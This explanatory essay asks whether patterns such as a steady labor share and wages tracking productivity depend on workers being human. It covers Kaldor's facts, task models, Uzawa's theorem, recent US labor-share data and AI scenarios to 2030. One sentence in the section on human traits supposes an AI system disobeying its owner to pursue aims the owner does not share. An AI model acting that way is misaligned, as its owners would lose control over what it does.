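# Which economic regularities depend on workers being human

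## Which regularities and which human traits are in question?

An economic regularity is a pattern that recurs in data from many countries or over many decades. Economists build theories to explain these patterns and use the patterns to forecast wages, growth and the distribution of income. Four of the best-known regularities concern work. Workers' share of national income has stayed roughly constant. Wages have risen about as fast as output per worker. Services that take a lot of human time, such as teaching and nursing, have become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As machines took over old kinds of work, new kinds appeared and kept people employed.

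Economists observed all four regularities in economies whose workers were human. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the same work without sharing all the traits of the people who used to do it, and past data cannot settle whether the regularities will continue. Someone who has only cooked at sea level has no reason to suspect that the boiling point of water depends on air pressure. Similarly, no statistical analysis of the last century can distinguish "wages rise with productivity" from "wages rise with productivity when the workers are human", because the workers were always human. Economists can only answer the question by working out what produced each regularity and whether a human trait was part of the cause.

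Economic patterns have ended before for this kind of reason. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, contrasts the industrial economy with the one that preceded it. Before industry, land was scarce, and population grew until an extra worker added only enough output to keep one person alive, so wages stayed near subsistence. Industrial economies could multiply machines quickly but not people, so labor became the scarce input and its average return rose about twenty-fold. An observer in 1700 could have cited centuries of evidence that subsistence wages were a law of economics.

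### Kaldor's facts

The standard list of long-run patterns comes from the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1961 proposed six "stylized facts" as a starting point for theories of growth. A stylized fact is a broad tendency, stated without the exceptions. As Smith (2019), in *The Great Ratios in economics*, recounts, Kaldor thought that theorists should be free to explain such tendencies without vouching for the historical accuracy of every detail. In plain words, the six are:

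1. Total output and output per worker grow at a steady rate, with no sign of productivity growth slowing down.
2. Capital per worker (machines, buildings, equipment) keeps increasing.
3. The rate of profit on capital is steady, at least in developed capitalist economies.
4. The ratio of capital to output shows no long-term trend.
5. Wages and profits take steady shares of income wherever investment takes a steady share of output.
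6. Productivity grows at appreciably different rates in different countries.

Many authors drop the sixth item on Kaldor's list. The fifth covers the pattern about wages as well as the one about shares. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the fraction of output that goes to workers, so if that fraction stays constant, wages must grow at the same rate as productivity. Rising service prices and the appearance of new work come from separate lines of research, not from Kaldor's list.

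Kaldor presented no systematic data for these regularities. In the same year, Lawrence Klein and Richard Kosobud tested a similar set of ratios on American figures for 1900 to 1953 and, in Smith's account, found significant trends in all but two, one of which was the share of wages. Robert Solow later remarked that it was "possible to question whether they are facts". More recently, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) examined postwar American and British data in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* and concluded that steady trends describe most of the series reasonably well. But they also found that growth per worker has slowed since the 1970s, British capital has risen relative to output, and the American labor share has fallen since 1990. Some of these patterns were therefore changing before AI could have had much effect on them.

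Economists also disagree about what explains these facts. Kaldor believed that orthodox theory, in which each input earns what it adds to output, could not account for them, but later textbooks present them as that theory's great success. Two explanations of the same pattern can depend on different human traits, so economists can agree on the pattern without knowing which trait matters.

### Marginal product, labor share and substitution

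The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. If three bakers make 300 loaves a day and a fourth raises the total to 360, the marginal product of a baker is 60 loaves. In a competitive market the wage settles at the value of those loaves, because an employer who offered less would lose the baker to a rival and one who offered more would lose money. The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits.

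What happens to both as machines accumulate depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. Economists usually handle this with the constant-elasticity (CES) production function, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write as

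Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. A and B measure how productive each unit of capital and labor is, and a sets the weight of capital. For example, suppose A and B equal 1, a equals one third, and labor stays at one unit while capital increases.

| Capital | Output (σ = 0.5) | Labor share (σ = 0.5) | Wage (σ = 0.5) | Output (σ = 2) | Labor share (σ = 2) | Wage (σ = 2) |
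|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 89% | 1.19 | 1.78 | 50% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 99.5% | 1.49 | 16.00 | 17% | 2.67 |

When σ is 0.5, adding capital makes workers scarce relative to machines. Output can never exceed 1.5, and nearly all the income goes to workers. When σ is 2, output keeps growing and the labor share falls towards zero. The wage rises in both cases, and with a hundred units of capital it is higher when σ is 2, even though the labor share has fallen sharply. People arguing about AI often confuse a falling labor share with a falling wage.

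At σ = 1, the shares do not change. If labor and capital are perfect substitutes (σ infinite), output is AK + BL, so adding machines leaves the wage at B while the labor share falls toward zero. Trammell and Korinek, citing the empirical literature, put today's elasticity at no more than 1. Much of the economic debate about AI concerns whether it will raise that elasticity, and by how much.

### The task model

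The task model describes how work is divided between people and machines, which a single elasticity for a whole economy hides. Output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The cost of a task done by a person is the wage divided by how much of the task that person completes. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the example of a smartphone, which needs design, chip manufacture, assembly, quality control, back-office work, advertising and transport. Assembly might go to craft workers, to less skilled workers with computerized equipment, or to robots. Automation, in this model, means that machines become good enough to take tasks from people. New tasks have the opposite effect, because they are kinds of work that did not exist before and that people at first do better than machines.

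The simplest model of automation dates to Joseph Zeira in 1998. In the version Aghion, Jones and Jones give in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, labor does each task until it is automated, and capital does it from then on. Output is Y = AK^α L^(1−α), where A is technology, K is capital, L is labor, and α is both the weight of the automated tasks and capital's share of income. Long-run growth per worker equals the growth rate of technology divided by (1 − α). Raising α from one third to one half therefore increases that growth from 1.5 to 2 times the growth rate of technology, and lowers labor's share of income from two thirds to one half.

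That prediction is wrong about the past. Automation has gone on for two centuries, but for most of the twentieth century neither growth nor capital's share of income rose as the model requires. Aghion and colleagues discuss two ways to fix the model. Perhaps the economy invents new tasks as fast as it automates old ones. Or tasks may be complements, so that those people still do become more expensive as the automated ones get cheaper. William Baumol first described this effect in services, and economists call it cost disease. Both fixes require that people continue to do some tasks better or more cheaply than machines.

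### The human traits

The human trait with the widest consequences is that people can't be copied. A firm that finds an outstanding engineer cannot order a thousand more, and a population takes decades to grow appreciably. The economist Robin Hanson considered the extreme case of a human mind stored as a computer file. In Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he pointed out that the number of such workers could grow as fast as factories make the hardware to run them. Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans* gives Hanson's rule for their wage, which is roughly the rent of the hardware plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies. If training costs a million dollars and there are a million copies, it adds one dollar to the cost of each. Extra copies are therefore cheap, though each still needs hardware and energy. *When AI Agents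 Compete for Jobs* (2025) raises the possibility that the AI agent with the best reputation could take over a whole labor market, much as a few firms dominate many kinds of software, which no single person could do.

People also work at a limited pace and need rest. Their pace determines how long a job takes, while their need for rest determines how many hours a day they and the equipment they use stand idle. *AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that AI systems operate without fatigue and in many places at once. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* adds that swings in employment, which take years among people, could happen much faster among agents.

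People learn slowly, then age and die, and much of what they learned is lost. Korinek thinks a machine would probably learn even the unwritten know-how of a niche trade, such as restoring antique clocks, faster than another human would.

Workers also have morale and interests. They resent pay cuts, work less hard when nobody is watching, and quit or strike. Employers design wages and contracts to account for this. An AI system might lack these motives and still disobey its owner because it pursues aims the owner does not share.

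The last trait involves customers as well as workers, because people value some services partly for being provided by a person. Korinek's examples include therapy, childcare, football, ballet and religious rites. In these cases, a machine could match a human in every measurable respect and still not be an acceptable substitute. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that this is true of many services. He asks whether parents would refuse far better machine care for a sick child because it lacked the human touch, and treats the preference as a disadvantage for machines that enough computing power can overcome.

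### Changing one trait at a time

We can find out which trait a pattern depends on by changing one trait in the mechanism that explains the pattern, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the pattern still follows.

In the table above, with σ at 0.5 and one unit of human labor, raising capital from one unit to four raises the wage from 0.67 to 1.19, because capital has grown while the number of workers has not. Now suppose workers can be copied without limit, and machine workers that can replace people in any job are added until there are four units of labor in all. Capital per unit of labor returns to its original level, so the wage falls back to 0.67. The human workers are as skilled as before and σ is unchanged, but their share of output is now one sixth. The wage stays at 0.67 as long as the number of machine workers keeps pace with other capital.

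If workers again cannot be copied but no longer need rest, the one worker can do three shifts a day. The wage per shift first drops to 0.79 because labor is more plentiful. But the supply of labor does not grow again, so the wage is back to 1.19 when capital reaches twelve units, and further capital raises it just as before. In this mechanism, then, rising wages depend on the limit to copying and not on the need for rest.

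The method has two weaknesses. First, traits interact, so changing them one at a time can understate their joint effect. For example, slow learning hardly matters if one trained copy can become a million. Second, changing one trait may also change things the method holds fixed. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in the task model, the economy-wide elasticity σ results from how people and machines divide up the tasks. Machines with new abilities change that division, so they may change σ too.

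### Partial and full automation

Much also depends on whether machines can do some tasks or all of them. Full automation here means that machines can do every economically valuable task at some finite cost, whether or not anyone uses them for it. This definition follows Restrepo, who calls the condition artificial general intelligence (AGI) and assumes that each kind of work takes a certain amount of compute, the stock of computing capacity available to run AI systems. If a machine could do an hour of a gardener's work for $500, gardening would meet the definition, but the gardener would keep the job because hiring the gardener would cost less. Trammell and Korinek argue that such cost gaps tend to close, because if the cost of a machine worker stays fixed while wages keep rising, building one eventually becomes profitable.

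Under partial automation, people keep at least one kind of work that machines cannot do, and this work can matter a great deal even when it is a small share of all tasks. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year. The share left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Because tasks are complements, labor still receives about two thirds of income. The argument no longer works if machines take over every task.

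Most of the dramatic results in this literature, such as a labor share that goes to zero or wages that settle at the cost of the compute that would replace a worker, assume full automation. In the standard task model, Acemoglu and colleagues rule out full automation by assuming that every group of workers has some tasks that neither capital nor any other group can do. This assumption is reasonable for studying robots and office software since 1980, but it means that the model's reassuring features cannot count as evidence about an economy where it fails.

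Early data also may not show which kind of economy is coming. Korinek describes simulations made with Donghyun Suh in which AI quickly automates a large block of work. The first few years look much the same whether or not machines go on to reach every task. If some tasks stay out of reach, wages collapse, then recover as capital builds up and labor becomes scarce again. If machines reach every task within five years, wages start to collapse in the third year, and labor ends up fully interchangeable with compute.

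## Why was labor's share of income stable, and is it still?

For about fifty years after the Second World War, workers' share of American income was roughly as steady as Kaldor said. It has since fallen to its lowest level on record. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve put the postwar range at 60 to 65 percent and dated the start of the decline to 2001.

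### The American record

Most commentators quote the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly series, which goes back to 1947. In that series, labor's share peaked at 66.2 percent in the last quarter of 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and was still 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent, but it dropped to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

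That number is already out of date. On November 5, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 53.0 percent for the third quarter and described it as the lowest in the series. This can be the lowest even though it is above 52.8 because the Bureau had revised its data from 2021 onward. The cost and price indexes in the new release imply that the second-quarter figure is now about 53.4 percent. Another revision is due on December 8.

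Labor's share of nonfarm business output has fallen eleven percentage points since 2000. Nonfarm businesses produce about three quarters of a gross domestic product (GDP) of roughly $33 trillion, so eleven points of their output is about $2.7 trillion a year.

The latest quarters deserve less weight than the trend. The labor share equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. During oil-driven inflation in the second quarter of 2026, unit labor costs rose at an annual rate of 1.9 percent and prices at 7.0 percent, so the share fell. Some of that fall may reverse, because pay usually takes time to catch up with prices. The share also varies widely from quarter to quarter. For all businesses including farms, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) shows it rising at an annual rate of 1.8 percent at the end of 2025, then falling at 4.9 percent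 in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.9 percent in the third.

### What measurement does to the number

The Bureau's figure leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves, although newspapers often call it labor's share of national income. Other measures give quite different levels, so a series can safely be compared only with its own past. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay was 49.6 percent of the whole economy's gross income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites figures from the Bureau that fall from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019.

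Much of the difference comes from the self-employed. Suppose a café owner works 2,000 hours a year and takes home $90,000. The owner's accounts don't separate pay for work from the return on the ovens and the lease. The Bureau assumes that owners earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If employees earn $30 an hour, $60,000 counts as labor income and $30,000 as capital income. The measure in International Business Times counts only employees, so it includes none of the $90,000 in labor's share. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the decline in the Bureau's published share was an artifact of how it split the income of the self-employed.

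Labor's share also depends on whether depreciation, the wearing out of equipment and buildings, is subtracted from output. Firms have to spend part of their output replacing worn-out capital, and neither workers nor owners can consume that part. If an economy produces 100, pays 60 in wages and loses 12 to depreciation, labor gets 60 percent of gross output and 68 percent of net output, which is what remains after depreciation. If the economy then moves to software and computers, which wear out faster, depreciation might rise to 16 while wages fall to 57. Labor's gross share would drop three points, but its net share would still be 68 percent. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that the postwar rise in capital's net share in rich countries came entirely from housing.

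The largest disagreement is over how to count intellectual property. American statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013. Take a firm that sells goods for 100, pays its production workers 60 and its researchers 10, and keeps 30 as profit. Under the old rule, output is 100 and labor's share is 70 percent. Under the new rule, the research is an asset worth 10 that the firm has produced for itself, so output is 110 and labor's share is 64 percent, even though nobody's pay has changed. As firms put more of their money into research and software, this treatment lowers the measured share further. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that the treatment accounts for the whole American decline. Their result depends on assigning all the extra income to capital, though some of it may be deferred pay to the people who created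 the asset, for example through shares in the company. Barr thinks changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

Whether labor's share appears to have fallen in other countries also depends on how it is measured. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) treats a sustained decline since the 1980s as a fact common to the major economies, and in 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman documented a decline in most countries and industries. But Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton later excluded housing and self-employment consistently from the data and found no general decline in advanced economies outside the United States. If they are right, a technology that every rich country uses cannot fully explain the American decline.

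### Cobb-Douglas production

The simplest explanation of a stable share is that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, equals 1. In 1928 the economist Paul Douglas and the mathematician Charles Cobb fitted a formula with this property to data on American manufacturing:

Y = K^α L^(1−α).

The marginal product of labor in this formula is (1 − α)Y/L. If workers earn their marginal product, total wages are (1 − α)Y, and labor's share is 1 − α however much capital there is. When capital doubles relative to labor, its return halves relative to the wage, so the ratio of capital income to labor income stays the same.

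This explanation doesn't depend on any human trait, so it would hold even if L consisted of horses. It therefore offers people little protection, because labor as a whole can keep its two thirds of income while the human part shrinks, as in the previous section's example of copied workers.

Cobb-Douglas also fits the evidence poorly. Most estimates of σ are below 1, and with α fixed, the formula keeps labor's share constant, so it cannot explain why the share fell. Economists who keep the formula have to let α rise, as it does with automation in Zeira's model.

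### Uzawa's theorem

Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that the share can be constant even if σ is not 1, provided technical progress takes a particular form. His theorem concerns balanced growth, in which output and capital grow at the same steady rate. It assumes that production has constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), that the economy builds capital out of its own output, and that the number of workers grows at a rate n that the economy does not control.

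The proof is short. Let F be the production function in year 0, so that Y₀ = F(K₀, L₀). Suppose output and capital both grow at the rate g + n. By year t both are e^((g+n)t) times as large as at the start, while labor is only e^(nt) times as large. Constant returns mean that year 0's technology would have produced year t's output if both inputs had grown by the larger factor. Therefore

Y_t = F(K_t, e^(gt) L_t).

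Labor-augmenting progress raises output as if technology had stayed the same and each worker had become e^(gt) workers. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the economy without AI grows this way, with g at 1.67 percent a year, so one worker counts as two after about 42 years. Effective labor grows as fast as capital, so neither becomes scarcer relative to the other, and their shares of income stay constant for any value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between them.

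Uzawa's theorem does not explain why progress should take this form. Daron Acemoglu and others have suggested that inventors look for ways to save on whichever input is becoming expensive, and in a growing economy that input is labor.

The theorem does depend on a human trait. It treats capital and labor differently because factories can make more machines but not more people. If the economy could also build workers out of its output, labor could grow as fast as capital without technical progress, and balanced growth would no longer require labor-augmenting progress. The section on copyable workers discusses what would then happen to the human part of the labor share.

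### Rising schooling

A difficulty with Uzawa's theorem is that much technical progress seems to have been in machines. Equipment, especially computers, has become much cheaper relative to other goods, so the same spending buys far more useful capital. If σ is below 1, this should have reduced capital's share of income, as in the left half of the previous section's table, but the shares hardly moved for decades.

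*Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* (2017), by Gene Grossman, Elhanan Helpman, Ezra Oberfield and Thomas Sampson, proposes a solution. In its model, people choose how long to stay in school, and capital complements schooling more than it complements raw labor. When machines improve, education pays better, so people study for longer. A better-educated workforce gets more out of each machine, which raises the demand for machines and increases capital's share. For a certain class of production functions, this increase exactly offsets the fall in capital's share that better machines would otherwise cause. The paper also shows that schooling must change how useful capital is, and that it isn't enough for schooling to multiply the amount of labor each person supplies, as it does in most models.

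This account depends on people learning slowly and having limited lives. A student gives up years of work to learn, and the next generation has to start again from nothing. People therefore extend their education gradually as machines improve. For an AI system that can be trained once and copied, more training costs close to zero per worker, and the length of a working life doesn't limit how much training it can have.

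In a companion paper, the same four economists used this mechanism to explain the decline, calculating that if growth in income per person slows by one percentage point, the model can account for between half and all of the fall in the American labor share. But productivity in nonfarm businesses has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, and the labor share's decline has sped up. A long-run model need not fit every short period, but a productivity slowdown cannot be causing the current decline.

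### Automation against better machines

In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024), Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu model all technical progress as improvements in machines. Labor's share of income falls when machines take over more tasks, but if tasks are complements, it rises when machines get better at the tasks they already do.

Suppose machines do 40 percent of tasks, a machine task costs as much as a human one, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. Capital then receives 40 percent of income. Now suppose machines improve until a machine task costs a quarter as much as a human task. Customers buy twice as much of each machine task relative to each human task, so relative spending on machine tasks halves and capital's share drops to 25 percent. If machines then expand to 57 percent of all tasks, capital's share returns to 40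 percent. The economy is richer and people do fewer of the tasks, but labor still receives 60 percent of income.

As in the economy that Aghion and colleagues describe, this can continue indefinitely without machines taking every task. But labor's share is stable only if the two kinds of progress stay in proportion, and it falls when automation outpaces the other kind. The same framework can therefore describe both the stable share in the decades before 2000 and the decline since.

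Labor's share recovers in the example only if there are still tasks that machines cannot do and the supply of workers for those tasks does not grow as machines get cheaper. Under these conditions, human tasks become expensive relative to machine tasks. If the workers could be copied, the cost of their tasks would fall along with the cost of hardware, and labor's share would not recover.

### Why the share fell

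Automation is the explanation most directly connected to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much work had shifted from people to machines and how much new work had appeared. According to Korinek and colleagues' summary, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. This fits the timing of the decline in labor's share fairly well.

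Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the global decline in labor's share to the falling price of investment goods. Their argument holds only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1, so that firms respond to cheaper machines by replacing many workers. If σ is below 1, the same fall in prices would have raised labor's share, and economists still dispute the value of σ.

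Other economists blame market power. A firm that pays 66 percent of its revenue in wages when it sells at cost pays only 60 percent when it charges 10 percent above cost. Labor's share can also fall without any firm changing its behavior. Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its output in wages and a more efficient firm pays 40 percent. If the second firm's share of the market grows from 20 to 40 percent, labor's average share drops from 64 to 58 percent. Economists call firms like the second superstar firms. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* cites research by Harrison on millions of firm records, which found that technology was the most important cause of the decline and that market power contributed less. The two are hard to separate, however, because superstar firms often owe their efficiency to new technology.

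Globalization may have had a similar effect. When American companies moved the labor-intensive stages of production abroad, the work left in the United States used more capital per worker. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin considered this the leading candidate to explain the decline, because labor's share fell most in the industries most exposed to imports. Barr lists workers' weaker bargaining power as another possible cause.

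If superstar firms or weaker unions explain most of the decline in labor's share, the decline is weak evidence about how easily machines replace people, and governments might reverse it with competition or labor policy. If automation explains most of it, AI could continue a decades-long trend.

Generative AI arrived too late to have caused most of the fall. By the time ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, labor's share had spent more than a decade mostly between 54 and 57 percent, so at least seven of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 were already gone. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the recent low to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

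Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's work, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of the total. Under their model's formula for the labor share, these figures imply that AI could have lowered the share by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points so far, depending on the scenario. AI could therefore have contributed to the steep decline of the past year, but not to most of the earlier decline. The estimate covers only work that AI does or helps with. Daco thinks AI has also concentrated profits in fewer firms, which the model leaves out because it assumes competitive markets.

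### Three paths to 2030

In a paper published in September 2026 by The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues trace the labor share forward from 60 percent in 2024 under different scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities. They chose 60 percent because it is the conventional value for the United States, so the changes are more informative than the levels. They divide work into cognitive occupations, which AI can affect, and all others, which it cannot.

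| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where AI does or helps with the task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
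| Labor share | about 59% | about 56% | 45% |

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. In the extreme case, labor's share falls 15 percentage points in six years, more than it has fallen in the United States since 2000. Average wages are still higher than they would be without AI, because output rises by more than labor's share falls. Pay in cognitive occupations, however, ends up 11.5 percent lower than without AI.

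Three effects determine the labor share. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over tasks faster than new ones appear, which lowers labor's share by about four percentage points. Human tasks then become more expensive relative to automated ones, and because tasks are complements (σ is again 0.5), customers spend more of their money on human tasks, which raises labor's share by about one point. Finally, firms want more capital than the economy can quickly supply, so the rental price of capital rises by 4.6 percent and about one more point of income shifts from labor to capital's owners.

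The last effect should fade as investment catches up. It matters most in the extreme scenario. If the rental price of capital stays at its original level, the formula gives a labor share of 49 percent in that scenario instead of 45. About four of the fifteen points depend on how fast companies can build data centers and other equipment.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption about new tasks. The modest scenario uses a ratio similar to that of recent decades, while the extreme one assumes that AI creates no new work for people. In the paper's survey, 10,980 American adults reported what they expected from AI. With their median answers as inputs, the model produced results close to those of the substantial scenario.

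The model may exaggerate the fall because it lets AI improve at newly automated tasks but does not let older machines improve at the tasks they did before 2024. In Jones and Liu's framework, this second kind of progress supports the labor share, and the paper acknowledges that leaving it out could matter. The model may also understate the fall because it assumes no rapid advances in machines that do physical work. In all three scenarios, machines take over none of the tasks done by construction workers, electricians and cleaners. The paper stops at 2030 largely because of this assumption.

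## Why have wages risen with productivity?

The labor share links wages to productivity:

w = λ × (Y/L)

The average wage, w, equals the labor share, λ, times output per worker, Y/L. This is an accounting identity, so it holds in every economy. If productivity rises 2 percent in a year while the labor share falls 1 percent, from 60 to 59.4 percent, the average wage rises about 1 percent. Average pay can track productivity over a long period only if the labor share is steady.

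The identity would also hold in an economy where output per worker and wages both stayed flat for a thousand years, so economists still have to explain why both rose.

### From average pay to typical pay

People who ask whether pay has kept up with productivity usually have an ordinary worker in mind, and care about what that worker can buy. Two more ratios then come in:

median real wage = (median pay / mean pay) × λ × (Y/L) × (output prices / consumer prices)

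Median pay is the pay of the worker in the middle of the distribution. If five workers earn $15, $20, $25, $30 and $60 an hour, the mean is $30 and the median is $25. If the best-paid worker's pay rises to $90, the mean rises to $36 but the median stays at $25.

The gap in prices arises because workers don't buy the same mix of goods and services that they produce. An economy's output includes machine tools and servers, whose prices have tended to rise more slowly than rents and medical bills. Suppose output prices rise 1 percent, consumer prices rise 2 percent, and a worker's productivity rises 2 percent. An employer who passes on the whole productivity gain raises the worker's pay by about 3 percent, but the worker can buy only 1 percent more.

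### American pay since 1948

The best-known comparison comes from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with close ties to the labor movement. EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) compares output per hour, after depreciation, with the hourly wages and benefits of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80 percent of the private workforce. From the start of 1948 to the end of 1979, productivity rose 117 percent and pay rose 91 percent. From then until the first quarter of 2026, productivity rose another 93 percent and pay only 34 percent. All of that pay increase came after the start of 1995, when pay was slightly lower than at the end of 1979 although productivity was 18 percent higher.

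EPI attributes the entire gap between typical pay and productivity to inequality, both among wage earners and between workers and owners of capital. The balance between the two seems to have changed around 2000. Until then the labor share was in its postwar range, so the gap that opened in the 1980s and 1990s must have come mostly from unequal pay among workers. Between early 2000 and the end of 2025, typical pay fell about 15 percent relative to productivity. The labor share of nonfarm business fell about 16 percent over the same period, to 53.8 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for the last quarter of 2025. The falling labor share could therefore account for most of the recent gap. This comparison is rough because EPI's measure covers the whole economy and subtracts depreciation, and the Bureau's series does neither.

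Productivity growth can still raise pay while the gap between productivity and pay widens. Suppose something unrelated to productivity takes one percentage point off pay growth every year. Pay will then stand still when productivity grows 1 percent and rise 1 percent when productivity grows 2 percent. The gap widens every year, but each extra point of productivity growth still adds a full point to pay growth. In *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada*, Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021) call the widening gap "divergence" and use "delinkage" for the case in which faster productivity growth no longer brings faster pay growth.

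In 2017, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tested whether pay in the United States had become delinked from productivity. They averaged growth in each over three years to allow for delays in setting wages, then regressed pay growth on productivity growth, controlling for unemployment. A coefficient of 1 would mean that pay growth rises by a point for every extra point of productivity growth, and 0 would mean that it doesn't respond at all. For 1973 to 2016, they found coefficients between 0.7 and 1 for average and median pay, and between 0.4 and 0.7 for the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers. They also found little sign that the gaps between pay and productivity widened faster when productivity grew faster, which counts against the idea that technology alone opened them. In later work with Greenspon, they found that pay and productivity had also diverged in Canada but remained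 substantially linked, though somewhat less strongly than in the United States.

EPI replied to the 2017 paper that a minor change in how the regression treats unemployment substantially weakens some of the results. The coefficients also come from correlations over time, so they could partly reflect other factors that affect both pay and productivity. EPI blames the gap on policy since the late 1970s, including tolerance of high unemployment, rare increases in the minimum wage and weak protection for unions. Those policies could have held down typical pay even if the coefficient is near 1, so the two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests.

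American pay has not kept up with productivity in the past year. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Over the same twelve months, private employers' compensation costs rose 3.4 percent, but wages and salaries fell 0.6 percent after inflation (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment Cost Index*, 2026). In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while unit labor costs fell at a rate of 0.7 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), so hourly pay grew at a rate of only about 2.9 percent before inflation.

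One year is a weak test, and this one included an oil shock. Real hourly compensation was 1.3 percent higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of about 6 percent, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) initially estimated that real hourly compensation was 0.1 percent lower than a year earlier.

### Why employers pay more when workers produce more

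When workers become more productive, employers would prefer to keep the gain, but they have to compete for the same workers. As long as employers as a group cannot get more workers, this competition raises wages to the workers' new marginal product.

Capital accumulation adds to the effect. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with technology A, the wage is

w = (1 − α) A (K/L)^α

Suppose α is one third and the number of workers stays fixed. If A rises by 10 percent, the wage rises by 10 percent at once. Higher output then leads to more investment, and capital builds up until its ratio to output returns to its starting level. By then the wage is about 15 percent higher than it was originally.

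The outcome is different if labor is in elastic supply, meaning that supply expands readily when the price rises, which keeps the price near the cost of production. Workers then keep arriving as long as the wage is above its old level. With capital unchanged, the workforce has to grow by a third (1.1³ = 1.33) to bring the wage back down. Output also grows by a third, so better technology enlarges the economy but leaves output per worker and the wage where they began.

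### Malthusian economies

For most of history, population growth did much the same thing. In the theory that Thomas Malthus published in 1798, people have more surviving children when they can afford to feed them, and the supply of land is fixed. Output per worker is

y = A (T/L)^β

where T is land and β measures how quickly returns fall as more people work the same fields. If β is one half and farming methods improve by 20 percent, population can grow by 44 percent before output per worker is back at subsistence. At half a percent a year this takes about seventy years, so a generation or two may live better than their grandparents did before the gain disappears.

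The theory predicts that countries with better land or technology will have more people per square mile, but that those people will be no richer. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested this in 2011 with data for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They needed a measure of technology that was not simply a result of having a large population. They used the time since the people of each territory took up farming, because early farmers kept a technological lead for thousands of years. As a further check, they used the number of local wild plant and animal species that people could domesticate to predict when farming began.

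Places that began farming earlier had much higher population density in 1500, as did places with better soil. The effects of both factors on income per person were small and statistically insignificant. Income estimates exist for only about thirty countries, so a real effect on income might have been hard to detect, but the effects on density were still large in those same countries. A more serious weakness is that historians' income figures for 1500 are partly guesswork, and some of the guesses assume that most people lived near subsistence.

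The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348–49 but left the land and tools intact. Over the next century, laborers' real wages roughly doubled, although farming had not improved much. Wages fell again as the population recovered.

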